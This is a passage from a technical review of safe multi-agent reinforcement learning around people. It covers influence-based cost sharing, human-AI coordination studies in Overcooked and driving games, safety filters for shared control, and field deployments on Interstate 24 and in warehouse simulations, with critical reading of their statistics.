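Zheng and colleagues offer no safety theorem for SafeDiSTL, so the evidence for it is experimental. For a violation by the whole team, such as pushing a package into an obstacle, the method assigns each robot a share based on its influence on the violation.

Designers first write the safety rule in signal temporal logic, which measures whether each run meets or breaks the rule, and by what margin. For the rule "the package never comes too close to an obstacle", the margin is the smallest clearance at any step of the run minus the required clearance. A margin of −0.04 metres is a violation of 0.04 metres.

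The algorithm then charges the team only when the violation becomes worse than at any earlier step:

| Step | Margin at this step | Worst violation so far | Cost charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.01 m | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.03 m | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −0.02 m | 0.03 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.04 m | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Without discounting, the charges add up to 0.04, the worst violation of the run.

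Each charge is then divided among the robots as follows:

1. The algorithm works backwards through a differentiable simulator, one that can calculate how a small change in any action would alter the rest of the run. This gives each robot's influence on the margin at each step.
2. It converts the influences at that step into shares. If they are 6, 3 and 1, the shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent.
3. It multiplies each share by the charge and by the number of robots. At step 3 in the table, the three robots receive costs of 0.036, 0.018 and 0.006, whose average is the original 0.02.
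4. Critics learn to predict each robot's future costs, so that a robot can also learn from decisions it made before the violation.
5. Each robot updates its policy with a priced advantage, as in MAPPO-Lagrangian, but the price applies to its own share of the cost. The algorithm adjusts the price to the team's average worst violation.

The shares measure how strongly a robot's action could affect the margin, but not whether it would increase or reduce it. A robot pulling the package away from the obstacle can therefore receive as large a share as one pushing it closer. The method also divides the cost according to each robot's influence at the moment the violation gets worse. If one robot sets the package on a collision course and another is better placed to stop it at the last moment, the second robot receives most of the cost. Zheng and colleagues list direction as future work and acknowledge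 that the divided costs do not give an unbiased estimate of how to reduce the shared cost.

Penalizing only the worst violation in a run has a drawback when people are nearby, because once a robot has bumped into a worker, further bumps add no penalty unless they are harder.

### What SafeDiSTL gained

In the transport task, three robots push a package past one, two or three obstacles. Zheng and colleagues trained each method with six seeds and tested every trained team from 500 starting positions. The second-to-last row is for a version of SafeDiSTL that splits each charge equally.

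| Method | Reached goal (1 obstacle) | No violation (1 obstacle) | Both (1 obstacle) | Both (3 obstacles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| SafeDiSTL, equal split | 8.4% | 75.3% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% | 3.5% |

Dividing the cost among the robots by influence instead of equally raised SafeDiSTL's safe success from 5.6 to 35.6 per cent. With an equal split, most teams avoided the obstacle but never delivered the package. This comparison is more informative than SafeDiSTL's fivefold lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian with one obstacle, because both versions of SafeDiSTL trained one shared network on the experience of all three robots, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian trained a separate network for each robot.

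The absolute figures are much less impressive than the ratios. SafeDiSTL still broke the safety rule in 18 per cent of runs with one obstacle and in 83 per cent with three. With three obstacles, it broke the rule slightly more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian, and its lead in safe success, 3.5 to 2.2 per cent, is small compared with the variation between seeds. A team that breaks the rule this often could not be used in a warehouse without a filter.

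MACPO had reduced average cost to zero in the 2021 benchmark, but here it violated the rule in about nine runs out of ten and never reached the goal. A good result on one benchmark may therefore not carry over to another.

In the navigation task, four agents must stay close enough to communicate while they pass through two gaps. SafeDiSTL reached the goal without losing communication in 43.9 per cent of runs, compared with 32.8 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 4.4 per cent for MACPO. It kept the team connected about as often as MAPPO-Lagrangian (54.7 per cent of runs, compared with 56.6), so its advantage came from reaching the goal more often. The constraint applied to communication, so hitting an obstacle did not count as a violation.

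In the traffic task, six agents control how many vehicles enter a city centre that becomes congested above about 8,800 vehicles. Unconstrained MAPPO completed the most trips but overloaded the centre. SafeDiSTL completed 71 per cent as many trips and reduced the time above the limit to 0.3 per cent of MAPPO's. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian also kept congestion very low, but they completed only 48 and 43 per cent as many trips. The division of costs does not explain SafeDiSTL's advantage here, because a version with an equal split completed 79 per cent as many trips as MAPPO and spent 0.5 per cent as much time above the limit. The improvement over the older methods more likely comes from penalizing only violations worse than any before, or from sharing one network.

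Influence-based costs therefore seem most useful when agents have different roles at each moment, as they do around a package. The method would be harder to use with people because, to calculate a robot's influence on the distance to a worker, the simulator would need to model how the worker responds to a small change in the robot's movement. If the simulated worker ignores the robots, the calculation leaves out every violation caused by the worker's reaction.

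### When the sensors are disturbed

In all these simulations, the agents received the observations that the designers intended. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that small, deliberate disturbances to some agents' observations can raise the safety cost substantially while the team's reward looks normal. They found this across several benchmarks and safe-learning algorithms.

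This finding means that operators cannot rely on performance figures to detect a safety problem. Warehouse operators who track only deliveries per hour might not notice that their robots are passing closer and closer to workers, so they also need to record distances, near misses and contacts. The finding does not give a failure rate for ordinary sensor noise, because these disturbances are chosen to cause harm.

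### Obstacles that follow a script

The obstacles in these experiments do not react to the agents as a person would. In Def-MARL's simulations, some obstacles never move. In the flight tests, the target drone flew in a figure of eight regardless of what the two drones watching it did. A worker might stop to let a robot pass, step back into its path to pick up a dropped scanner, or walk up to it out of curiosity.

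Collision-free tests with scripted obstacles or a training partner therefore do not establish an upper bound on the collision rate with people. More episodes with the same script would only tighten the bound on the collision rate under that script.

Scripted tests can also make robots look more dangerous than they are, because people usually get out of the way. A robot that hits a scripted obstacle in 2 per cent of runs might hardly ever touch an attentive worker. But if workers prevent most collisions by stepping aside, the contact rate could rise when their attention slips late in a long shift, even though the robots have not changed.

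## Experiments with human participants

Unlike scripted obstacles, people react and adapt to the agents they meet. Studies with participants show that agents trained only with copies of themselves cooperate less well with people, and that training with better partners recovers some of the loss. Most of these studies measure the team's score. The few that count collisions use a game, a driving simulator or a virtual obstacle, so none of them measures how often people get hurt.

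### Agents that had never met a person

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test that most later studies use, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. The test has five kitchen layouts, some so cramped that the cooks easily get in each other's way.

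One study compared three kinds of agent. The first trained by self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner. The second trained with a population of other learning agents. The third trained with a human model, a neural network trained to imitate people from about eight recorded games per layout.

Sixty people recruited online each played all five layouts with the same kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the other two agents in three layouts, and about as much as the better of them in the other two layouts. The overall difference was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation, where a second imitation model took the person's place. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people worked out what the self-play agents expected and adapted to them, which an imitation model cannot do.

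An agent that coordinates badly can still earn an acceptable score if people keep moving out of its way. In the Coordination Ring layout, the cooks walk around a central counter, and the self-play agents usually moved as if everyone would go around in the same direction. When a person went the other way, they kept colliding until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model was more flexible about its route when it carried onions, but when taking a dish to a finished soup it kept to the shorter path even if a person was standing in it. These observations are informal, and the study measured performance only by reward.

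An inaccurate human model can also make an agent perform worse. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning program that computes its moves from a model of its partner, using an imitation model as the simulated person. The program did well when it had the simulated person's exact policy, but got stuck in loops when it instead had a second imitation model, trained on different games by the same pool of players. The two imitation models probably resembled each other more than either resembled a new person.

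### Training with a wider range of partners

Self-play agents fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners of any kind because they learn conventions that only their own copies share. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired agents with copies of themselves and with agents trained the same way from a different random seed. The table gives average scores for ordinary self-play and for their method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC).

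| Layout | Self-play, with a copy | Self-play, with another seed | SBC, with a copy | SBC, with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |

SBC creates unfamiliar partners by penalising them for coming near certain situations. For example, a partner that loses points in the lower corridor learns to go round the top. The main agent plays half its training games with copies of itself and half with these partners, and it is not told which situations they avoid. Early in training, the algorithm chooses which situations to penalise almost at random. Later it seldom penalises essential ones, such as picking up a dish, because learning to work with a partner that cannot cook is not useful. In Counter Circuit, removing the penalised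 partners from training cut the score with other seeds from 168 to 38.

Forty people then played one-minute games with seven kinds of agent in all five layouts, without knowing which agent they had. SBC scored highest in every layout, and participants rated its coordination highest. Agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which Kang and colleagues attribute to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

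Training in varied environments helps, as does training with varied partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP). First, several agents learn by self-play in thousands of computer-generated kitchens. Then a new agent trains in such kitchens with frozen copies of those agents, including copies saved early in training, which stand in for unskilled partners. The new agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

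In the test, 73 participants played one game with each of six agents, in a layout that CECP had never seen. Four of the other agents had trained in that layout. CECP still earned the highest average score, and participants rated it as less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

CECP predicted people's movements better than chance, and it was more accurate when the person and agent did better in the game. Zhang, Liang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. If the same held in a warehouse, a robot's predictions would be worst for new or confused workers, who may also be the least able to get out of its way.

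An agent also has to detect when its partner changes. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes TALENTS, an agent that infers its partner's strategy during the game. When the partner changed halfway through, a version that could not update its initial inference scored noticeably lower in the second half. The paper's study with people measured team score and subjective ratings, as most studies of this type do.

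### What a score says about collisions

A collision in Overcooked has little in common with being hit by a robot, because the game has no speed, force or injury. Participants in *CooT* (2025), another study of this kind, were told that two players cannot occupy the same location and that the goal is to serve as many orders as possible. If one cook walks into the other, the move fails and the team loses a little time.

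Kang and colleagues counted collisions, which they define as blocked attempts to move, and SBC had the fewest per delivery. However, this figure falls when a pair delivers more, as well as when it collides less. Suppose one agent blocks a person 12 times in a minute while the pair delivers four soups, and another blocks the person 12 times in a minute while the pair delivers eight. The second agent has half as many collisions per delivery, although the person was blocked just as often.

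*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a road-crossing game with heavy penalties for collisions. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and each tries to cross the same junction first. Each starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. The first to cross gains 50. In a collision, both lose all their points, and the pedestrian receives −150 and the vehicle −100.

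The researchers recorded 3,456 games played by 96 people and looked for what distinguished the good ones. In the good games, the outcome became clear early, one player went while the other yielded, and the player with the head start usually kept priority. The researchers wrote these principles into the instructions for a large language model. Because the model was too slow for live play, they then trained a small, fast policy to copy its decisions.

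When people played with these policies in real time, the version with the principles earned the pair almost four times as many points as a version that knew only the task and the scoring rules, and 43 per cent more than two people earned playing together. Its lead over a version told to put avoiding collisions first was much smaller, at 12 per cent. In a separate test, agents trained by reinforcement learning on the task reward alone did poorly, but adding the principles to the reward helped.

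Points still mix safety with speed. A pair can earn at most 150 points without a collision and gets −250 with one. If a policy collides in 5 per cent of games and the pair averages 140 points in the others, the overall average is 120.5. That is slightly higher than the average for a policy that never collides but hesitates, so that the pair averages 120. Yang and colleagues do report collision probabilities for the language models, but another neural network predicted these by judging two-second clips in which the human player's recorded movements continued regardless of what the language model did.

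In the recorded games, the vehicle was more likely to cross first even when neither side had an advantage in position or speed. The pedestrian had more to lose from a collision. A robot that learns from such games could come to rely on people's caution, as the self-play cooks did.

### Two people guiding a tool with a robot

*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* tested three of the training methods from earlier sections with human operators. A person and a robot push the same simulated surgical instrument, and their forces add up. Together they must move it along a straight path, steer it around an obstacle and finish within a centimetre of the goal. In the tests with people, the obstacle was a virtual sphere with a radius of 5 centimetres.

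The methods were MADDPG, a version of MAPPO with memory (rMAPPO), and the epigraph form, which treats safety as a separate limit. For MADDPG and rMAPPO, touching the obstacle only lowered the reward. Each method trained one robot policy with each of two simulated people:

- The *learned* partner was a second neural network that started from nothing and trained together with the robot. It used no recordings of people.
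- The *fixed* partner followed a formula. It pulled the instrument like a damped spring towards a point 4 centimetres further along the path. The researchers chose the stiffness to suit the task and did not measure it from people.

Two operators then took over the human side with a hand-held stylus. Each completed five episodes with each of the six robot policies, 60 episodes in all. An episode counted as a success if the instrument reached the goal in time, even if it had passed through the obstacle.

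| Method | Partner in training | Successes | Average steps | Steps within 7.5 mm of obstacle | Steps overlapping obstacle | Steps with opposed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | fixed | 10 of 10 | 551 | 3.7% | 1.9% | 59% |
| MADDPG | learned | 9 of 10 | 787 | 1.1% | 0% | 90% |
| rMAPPO | fixed | 10 of 10 | 625 | 4.1% | 2.1% | 69% |
| rMAPPO | learned | 7 of 10 | 899 | 3.7% | 0.4% | 99.7% |
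| Epigraph | fixed | 10 of 10 | 543 | 0.2% | 0% | 26% |
| Epigraph | learned | 10 of 10 | 668 | 1.0% | 0% | 94% |

All the policies trained with the fixed partner succeeded every time. With the learned partner, success fell to 90 per cent for MADDPG and 70 per cent for rMAPPO, while the epigraph method still succeeded every time and never touched the obstacle.

MADDPG and rMAPPO, trained with the fixed partner, always reached the goal, but the instrument was inside the obstacle for about 2 per cent of the steps. This is the most worrying result, and the success column does not show it. For MADDPG, the overlap lasted roughly 11 steps per episode, or a fifth of a second, which could be serious in surgery if the instrument were inside the wrong tissue. The overlap varied a lot between episodes, so a few of them probably account for most of it.

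Simulation had given no warning of this. With the fixed partner and the same kind of sphere, both methods had recorded no overlap and no time in the 7.5-millimetre danger zone, to two decimal places. Simulation had also been too pessimistic about the task. MADDPG had run out of time in simulation with either partner, yet the operators finished 19 of 20 episodes with it. Real people made these policies more successful, and some of them less safe. (The comparison is not exact, because the simulated figures average four training runs and the operators met only one policy from each condition.)

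### Why the learned partner did worse

One explanation, suggested by the forces, is that two networks trained together can learn to push against each other and steer by small differences in force. This balance depends on both sides, and the operators did not know the convention. With the rMAPPO policy trained with the learned partner, the two sides pushed in opposing directions in 99.7 per cent of the steps in which both applied noticeable force. Every method produced more opposition when trained with the learned partner than with the fixed one.

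Another possible explanation is that the policies trained with the learned partner were simply weaker, since they had mostly performed worse in simulation too. The test also gave the fixed partner an advantage. Software calculated the operator's force from the distance between the stylus and the instrument, because the stylus did not measure force. The software used a damped-spring formula of the same type as the fixed partner's, though with a stiffer spring, so policies trained with the fixed partner were used to forces of roughly that kind. A simple spring might be a less suitable partner in a task where the robot felt the operator's hand directly.

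The numbers are also small. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent. If rMAPPO's two policies were equally reliable, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of all three failures occurring with the policy trained with the learned partner. Ten episodes without overlap are compatible with overlap in up to 26 per cent of future episodes, even for the same two operators. The researchers had also calibrated the stylus using these operators' movements. The study describes its results as evidence of feasibility and makes no claim about operators in general.

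The epigraph method's result fits its design. It chose its settings so that the critics predicted a small clearance from the obstacle, equivalent to about 1.25 millimetres, and it did not reduce that clearance to move faster. As a result, in simulations with the learned partner, it took wider detours and followed the intended path much less closely than rMAPPO. On a harder obstacle with holes in it, where the robots worked with the fixed partner, it avoided contact but strayed from the path by about 26 millimetres on average, compared with 8 for rMAPPO. No method got within the required centimetre of the goal on this obstacle.

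### Carrying a load with two humanoid robots

Barrier filters can stop an unsafe push before it happens, but they complicate learning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *SAGE* (safety-aligned gradient enforcement) for three carriers who hold the same load. Each robot's policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on what the robot observes, which ends in a simple formula for its next movement. An engineer can see from the tree why the robot proposed a movement. A joint barrier filter then finds the set of movements closest to those proposed that satisfies all the safety constraints.

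When a person is one of the carriers, the filter measures their movement, treats it as a fixed input, and can change only the robots' movements. Suppose, as a simplification, that the load moves at the average of the three carriers' speeds and may approach a wall at no more than 0.3 metres per second. If all three carriers are robots that would otherwise move at 0.4, the filter slows each to 0.3. If one is a person walking at 0.4, the two robots must slow to 0.25. If the person walks at 1.2, the robots must move backwards at 0.15.

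The filter's guarantee depends on two conditions. First, at least one combination of robot movements must satisfy the constraints. If the robots in the example could stop but not reverse, no such combination would exist once the person walked faster than 0.9 metres per second. Second, the model that predicts the next state must be accurate enough. Li and colleagues say designers can add a known limit on the model's error to the safety margin, but they do not claim the system will stay safe without such a limit.

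A person's next movement can add to the model's error. If the robots have slowed to 0.25 metres per second and the person speeds up from 0.4 to 0.7 before the next measurement, the load approaches the wall at 0.4 metres per second, which is above the limit. A bound on the model's error would have to account for how quickly people change pace, as well as the physics of the load.

### Two corrections to the training

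A policy that trains behind a filter can come to depend on it. Suppose the filter cuts a robot's speed to 0.7 metres per second whether the robot proposes 1.2 or 1.3. Both proposals lead to the same outcome, so training does not favour the slower one, and the robot may go on proposing unsafe speeds.

SAGE's first correction, SAIL, replaces the hard limit with a soft one while the algorithm computes policy updates. The soft limit balances closeness to the proposal against a penalty of strength κ for breaking the constraint. With κ = 4, a proposal of 1.2 becomes 0.80 and a proposal of 1.3 becomes 0.82. Any change in the proposal changes the result by 1/(1 + κ) as much, so the algorithm can distinguish the two proposals. The exact filter still checks every movement the robots make, during and after training.

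The other correction, TALO, deals with teamwork. Each robot normally calculates its policy update as if its teammates' proposals were fixed, but the shared load and the joint filter make what each robot can do depend on the others' proposals. TALO also calculates an update for the team as a whole and adjusts the robots' separate updates whenever they are not approaching it fast enough. In the experiments, this halved the gap between the separate updates and the team's update. The method does not guarantee that the team's update is the best one.

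Li and colleagues tested the corrections in nine simulated settings, including narrow gates, winding corridors and a maze. HAPPO, which trains robots one at a time, was the baseline.

| Method | Success | Steps with a collision, per 1,000 | Runs with a dropped load | Proposals that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, no filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% | not reported |
| HAPPO with filter | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% | 24.2% |
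| TALO with filter | 66.9% | 1.4 | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| SAIL with filter | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% | 12.4% |
| SAGE (both, with filter) | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% | 14.2% |

Adding the filter to HAPPO cut collisions by 98.5 per cent but reduced success from 67.3 to 59.3 per cent. With both corrections, success rose to 71.0 per cent and collisions fell further. SAGE had a higher success rate than the filtered baseline in all nine settings. Its lead over unfiltered HAPPO is less certain, since it was ahead in only six.

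Dropped loads matter as much to a person holding one end. The filter more than doubled the drop rate, from 16.0 to 37.4 per cent. A plausible reason is that it abruptly changes one carrier's movement while the others carry on, which tilts or jerks the load. SAGE reduced the rate to 20.8 per cent, still higher than with no filter. The constraints covered collisions but not injuries from a falling load. Preventing both would require additional constraints on the load's tilt and on the grip.

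Some collisions occurred even though the filter ran at every step. Li and colleagues attribute them to the limits of the prediction model. About one in seven of SAGE's proposals still broke a constraint, so the policies would not be safe without the filter.

### The physical demonstration

All of those percentages come from simulation. In a separate demonstration, two Unitree G1 humanoid robots and a person carried a board through a room, with four recorded trials in each of two formations. Each trip took about two minutes. The board tilted no more than about 2 degrees for 95 per cent of the time, and its smallest clearance from obstacles was just over 9 centimetres. In other trials, the team carried an octagonal table through confined passages.

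The trials show that the trees and the filter can run on real robots while a person holds the load, which few methods in this field have done. They do not establish a failure rate, because even if all eight recorded trials were free of failures, the true rate could be as high as 31 per cent. Understandably, the trials did not test unfiltered robots for comparison. The published measures describe the board's motion, not the forces on the person. Carrying a table is also easier with a cooperative partner who knows the purpose of the demonstration than with a tired removal worker.

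### When the filter corrects the person

A filter can also act on the person's own commands, as driver assistance in a car does. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) studied how this feels to the driver by comparing two filters in a realistic racing simulator, where the driver had to stay on the track and avoid another car.

Both filters used the same learned estimate of the safety margin the car could keep if it acted optimally from then on. The conventional filter did nothing until that margin reached zero, then took over completely. The human-centred filter chose the action closest to the driver's that met a barrier condition on this margin. It used a neural network instead of a model of the car. The researchers did not verify the network, so the evidence for the filter's safety is experimental.

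Eighty-three people took part, in three groups with similar driving experience. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with one of the filters or with none, then five minutes without help again. During the middle session, participants knew only that they might receive help.

The human-centred filter intervened more often than the conventional one, for 30.3 per cent of the driving time compared with 19.7 per cent. But it changed the driver's steering, throttle and brakes less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305, on a scale from −1 to 1 for each control. Drivers with the human-centred filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those with the conventional one, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of drivers with no filter. So people minded frequent small corrections less than larger, less frequent ones, at least when arrows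 on the screen showed them what the filter was doing.

Drivers with the human-centred filter also left the track far less often than unassisted drivers and had almost no failures overall. The differences in safety between the two filters were not statistically significant, nor was the reduction in collisions with the other car. Oh and colleagues give two likely reasons for the collision result. They trained the filter with ordinary opponents rather than ones that try to cause a crash, because a filter prepared for such opponents would never let the driver overtake. Unassisted drivers also often ran off the track after a reckless overtaking attempt before they could hit the other car, so their collision count may understate how dangerously they drove.

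The comparison is relevant to collaborative robots because people may switch off a filter they dislike. Oh and colleagues mention drivers who disable working lane-keeping systems because the car bounces between the lane markings. People could react the same way to a robot that repeatedly jerks a shared load to a halt, even if every stop is justified.

Oh and colleagues warn that drivers may come to rely on a filter they like and fail to develop their own skill, and they included the last unassisted session to check for this. Ten minutes of assistance is too short to show what happens over months. Drivers who trust the filter may also brake later or attempt overtakes they would otherwise avoid, and the filter would then have to handle situations that were rare when the researchers measured its failure rate.

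## Evidence from roads and warehouses shared with people

Experiments with recruited participants usually last minutes or hours. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, two projects have used learned controllers on ordinary commuter traffic for longer. One ran 100 cars for five days in November 2022 with a controller trained by single-agent methods. The other has used a team of agents trained with MAPPO to set speed limits since March 2024. In both projects, components outside the learned policy restrict what it can do. Neither has produced enough evidence to show how the learned policy affects the risk of a crash.

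### A hundred cars in the morning rush

The CIRCLES project aimed to smooth out stop-and-go waves, the jams that human driving creates even without an obstruction. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the controller that ran on 97 of the project's 100 cars. The project trained it with PPO, the single-agent method that MAPPO adapts. In the simulator, one automated car drove behind a replay of a real driver's recorded movements, and simulated human drivers followed it. The subtitle of the project's paper on the learning method, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024), also describes the algorithms as single-agent. On the road, a central server coordinated the cars by collecting their speeds and sending back target speeds, although they had not been trained as a team.

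The reward penalized hard acceleration, fuel use, departures from the target speed, and gaps that were too short or too long. It set no limit on collisions. The learned policy could change only two settings of the factory cruise control: the maximum speed and the following gap, which had three options of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. Software also kept the requested speed between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average. The factory system still did the braking and handled cars that cut in. The project hired and trained more than 150 drivers, who turned on the controller themselves.

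The researchers had also developed controllers that command acceleration directly, but these bypass the car's own safety commands and need a substitute for them. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested one in simulation with a failsafe that brakes at 3 metres per second squared when a cautious estimate of the time to collision falls to 6 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the failsafe starts braking at a gap of 30 metres. If the car in front then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 56 metres. That leaves the automated car 86 metres to stop in, but it needs 150. A safety layer with no learned parts can therefore still fail if it assumes that other drivers will brake gently.

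In the road test, the controllers were engaged only 38 per cent of the time on 16 November, compared with 78 per cent the next day. A simulation with the controller always on would have missed this low engagement. Lee and colleagues attribute the next day's increase to drivers becoming more comfortable with the system and to more reliable communication. Their maps of fuel use show some waves shrinking as active cars passed through, but they conclude only that the cars may have helped.

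*Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet drove 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours. Even if none of the cars had crashed, the zero-event calculation would rule out only crash rates above about one per 7,600 miles. The evidence about any one controller is even weaker, because the controllers were often off and the team kept changing the software during the week.

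*Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites Kalra and Paddock's estimate that establishing the safety of an automated driving system with the desired confidence would take billions of kilometres of road testing. At the Nashville fleet's pace, one billion kilometres would take about 27,000 weeks, or more than 500 years.

### Speed limits set by a trained team

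The second project has far more exposure. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 67 agents along 17 miles of the same highway. Every 30 seconds, each agent chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for one gantry, a frame over the road. In their first six months, the agents made about 34 million decisions, which affected about 28 million trips.

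In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents with MAPPO on a simulated seven-mile stretch of road, then gave all 67 agents the same trained network. They assumed that only 5 per cent of the simulated drivers would comply with the speed limits, because they expected low compliance on the real road.

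This is a documented case of a team trained with a CTDE method operating among the public, although the agents are not fully independent. Each agent receives the traffic speed and occupancy from two nearby sensors and the speed limit that the next agent downstream has just chosen. The agents therefore decide in sequence, starting with the one farthest downstream.

Their reward is a weighted sum of three terms. The first penalises high limits in congestion, the second encourages a gradual slowdown before a queue, and the third favours high limits when the road is clear. There is no cost budget, and safety depends partly on rules outside the network:

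- A mask removes any choice that would make the limit drop by more than 10 mph from one gantry to the next. Drivers may see 70, 60 and 50, but not 70, 50 and 30.
- Three further rules keep the limits close to actual traffic speeds, cap them at the local maximum and remove isolated jumps such as 30, 60, 50.
- The traffic centre's software checks the limits again before posting them. Its operators monitor the road and can lower the maximum, for example during roadworks.

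These rules apply whatever the network outputs, much like a shield, but they control only the signs and cannot ensure that drivers brake in time.

Zhang and colleagues report that the learned policy acts without intervention up to 98 per cent of the time. That figure excludes gantries with a maximum speed limit below 70 mph, and the rate is lower in heavy traffic.

| Direction | All gantries, all day | 70 mph gantries, all day | 70 mph gantries, peak hours |
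|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound | 81.3% | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound | 87.4% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

Many of the interventions in the first column are routine, because the agents learned as if every gantry allowed 70 mph and the software has to correct them wherever the maximum is lower. The last column is more informative, because it shows that the rules changed about one decision in seven during eastbound peak hours.

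### What the cameras and operators revealed

Field data also showed that a system can appear to perform better when it is evaluated with its own sensors. Zhang and colleagues counted a warning as successful if a sign showed 30 mph to a vehicle that was about to meet traffic slower than that. The success rate was 98.0 per cent when measured with the roadside radar that also supplied the agents' inputs, but 88.6 per cent when measured with a separate network of high-resolution cameras. The radar data are averages over time and space, so they miss some short slowdowns. A warehouse that counts near misses only with its robots' own sensors could have the same problem.

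The older rule-based algorithm scored 74.4 per cent on the camera data, so the learned policy gave better warnings. However, a warning counted as successful whether or not the driver slowed down.

The deployment also changed how people worked. The agents responded to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, while the traffic centre's records of these events began more than nine minutes after the congestion did. Some staff therefore started to treat an unusual drop in the speed limits as a sign of an incident and check nearby cameras. This probably helps them find crashes sooner, but if they come to rely on it, they may be slower to notice an incident that the agents miss. A simulator with fixed human behaviour would not show either effect.

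### Did the signs prevent crashes?

Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before variable speed limits began in June 2023 with crashes in the year after. They called the signs "active" when the limit was below the maximum. For the earlier year, they used old traffic data to work out when the signs would have been active.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
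| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The paper's headline figure, a 26 per cent reduction in the crash rate, matches the sum of the 14 per cent fall and the 12 per cent rise. It therefore rests on the assumption that crashes would have risen by 12 per cent at active times too. The more usual method, dividing one ratio by the other, gives a reduction of about 24 per cent. The total number of crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6 per cent.

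None of this can be credited to the learned policy. The rule-based algorithm ran the signs until 8 March 2024, so the learned policy controlled them for only about three and a half months of the second year, and the researchers pooled the two periods. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier incident, fell by half, but the same highway project's system for closing lanes around blockages may have contributed.

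A fairer test would alternate the two algorithms week by week. Suppose the learned policy really reduced crashes at active times by 14 per cent, from 18.4 a month. If crashes occur independently, the test would have to run for nearly seven years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The system had gone through 16 software releases by December 2024, so the policy under test would probably change long before the result was clear. Deaths and serious injuries are rarer than crashes, so detecting a change in them would take even longer.

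### Warehouse workers as simulated agents

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues, 2022) studies warehouses in which people move items from shelves onto driverless vehicles. A manager agent assigns each person and vehicle to a zone. Each person and vehicle has a separate policy that then chooses a shelf location in that zone, and a conventional path planner finds the shortest route. Control is partly central because the manager continues to assign zones during operation.

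In the version with human pickers, a picker earns 0.1 for each item loaded. A vehicle earns 0.1 for each item it receives and another 0.1 for delivering the order. Both lose 0.01 at every time step, so saving ten steps is worth as much as loading an item. The reward contains no safety term and no separate penalty for contacts, near misses or the distance people walk.

The human pickers in the study are simulated agents that learn along with the vehicles, and they always go where the policies send them. A real picker might stop to help a colleague or decide that another aisle is quicker. All the tests ran in two simulators, and in one of them the pickers were also robots. In the largest single warehouse, with eight human pickers and 16 vehicles, the best learned team completed 1,371 order lines per hour (an order line is one product in an order), compared with 1,230 for the better of two standard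 industry methods. Krnjaic and colleagues mention employee welfare only as a reason to add objectives such as travel distance in future work.

The learned policies choose destinations but do not steer, so in a real warehouse a separate system would have to prevent collisions. The choice of destinations would still affect the risk of collisions. If every item requires one meeting between a person and a vehicle, an 11 per cent higher pick rate means 11 per cent more meetings per hour. If the chance of contact at each meeting stayed the same, workers would be hit 11 per cent more often.

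### Safety standards for industrial robots

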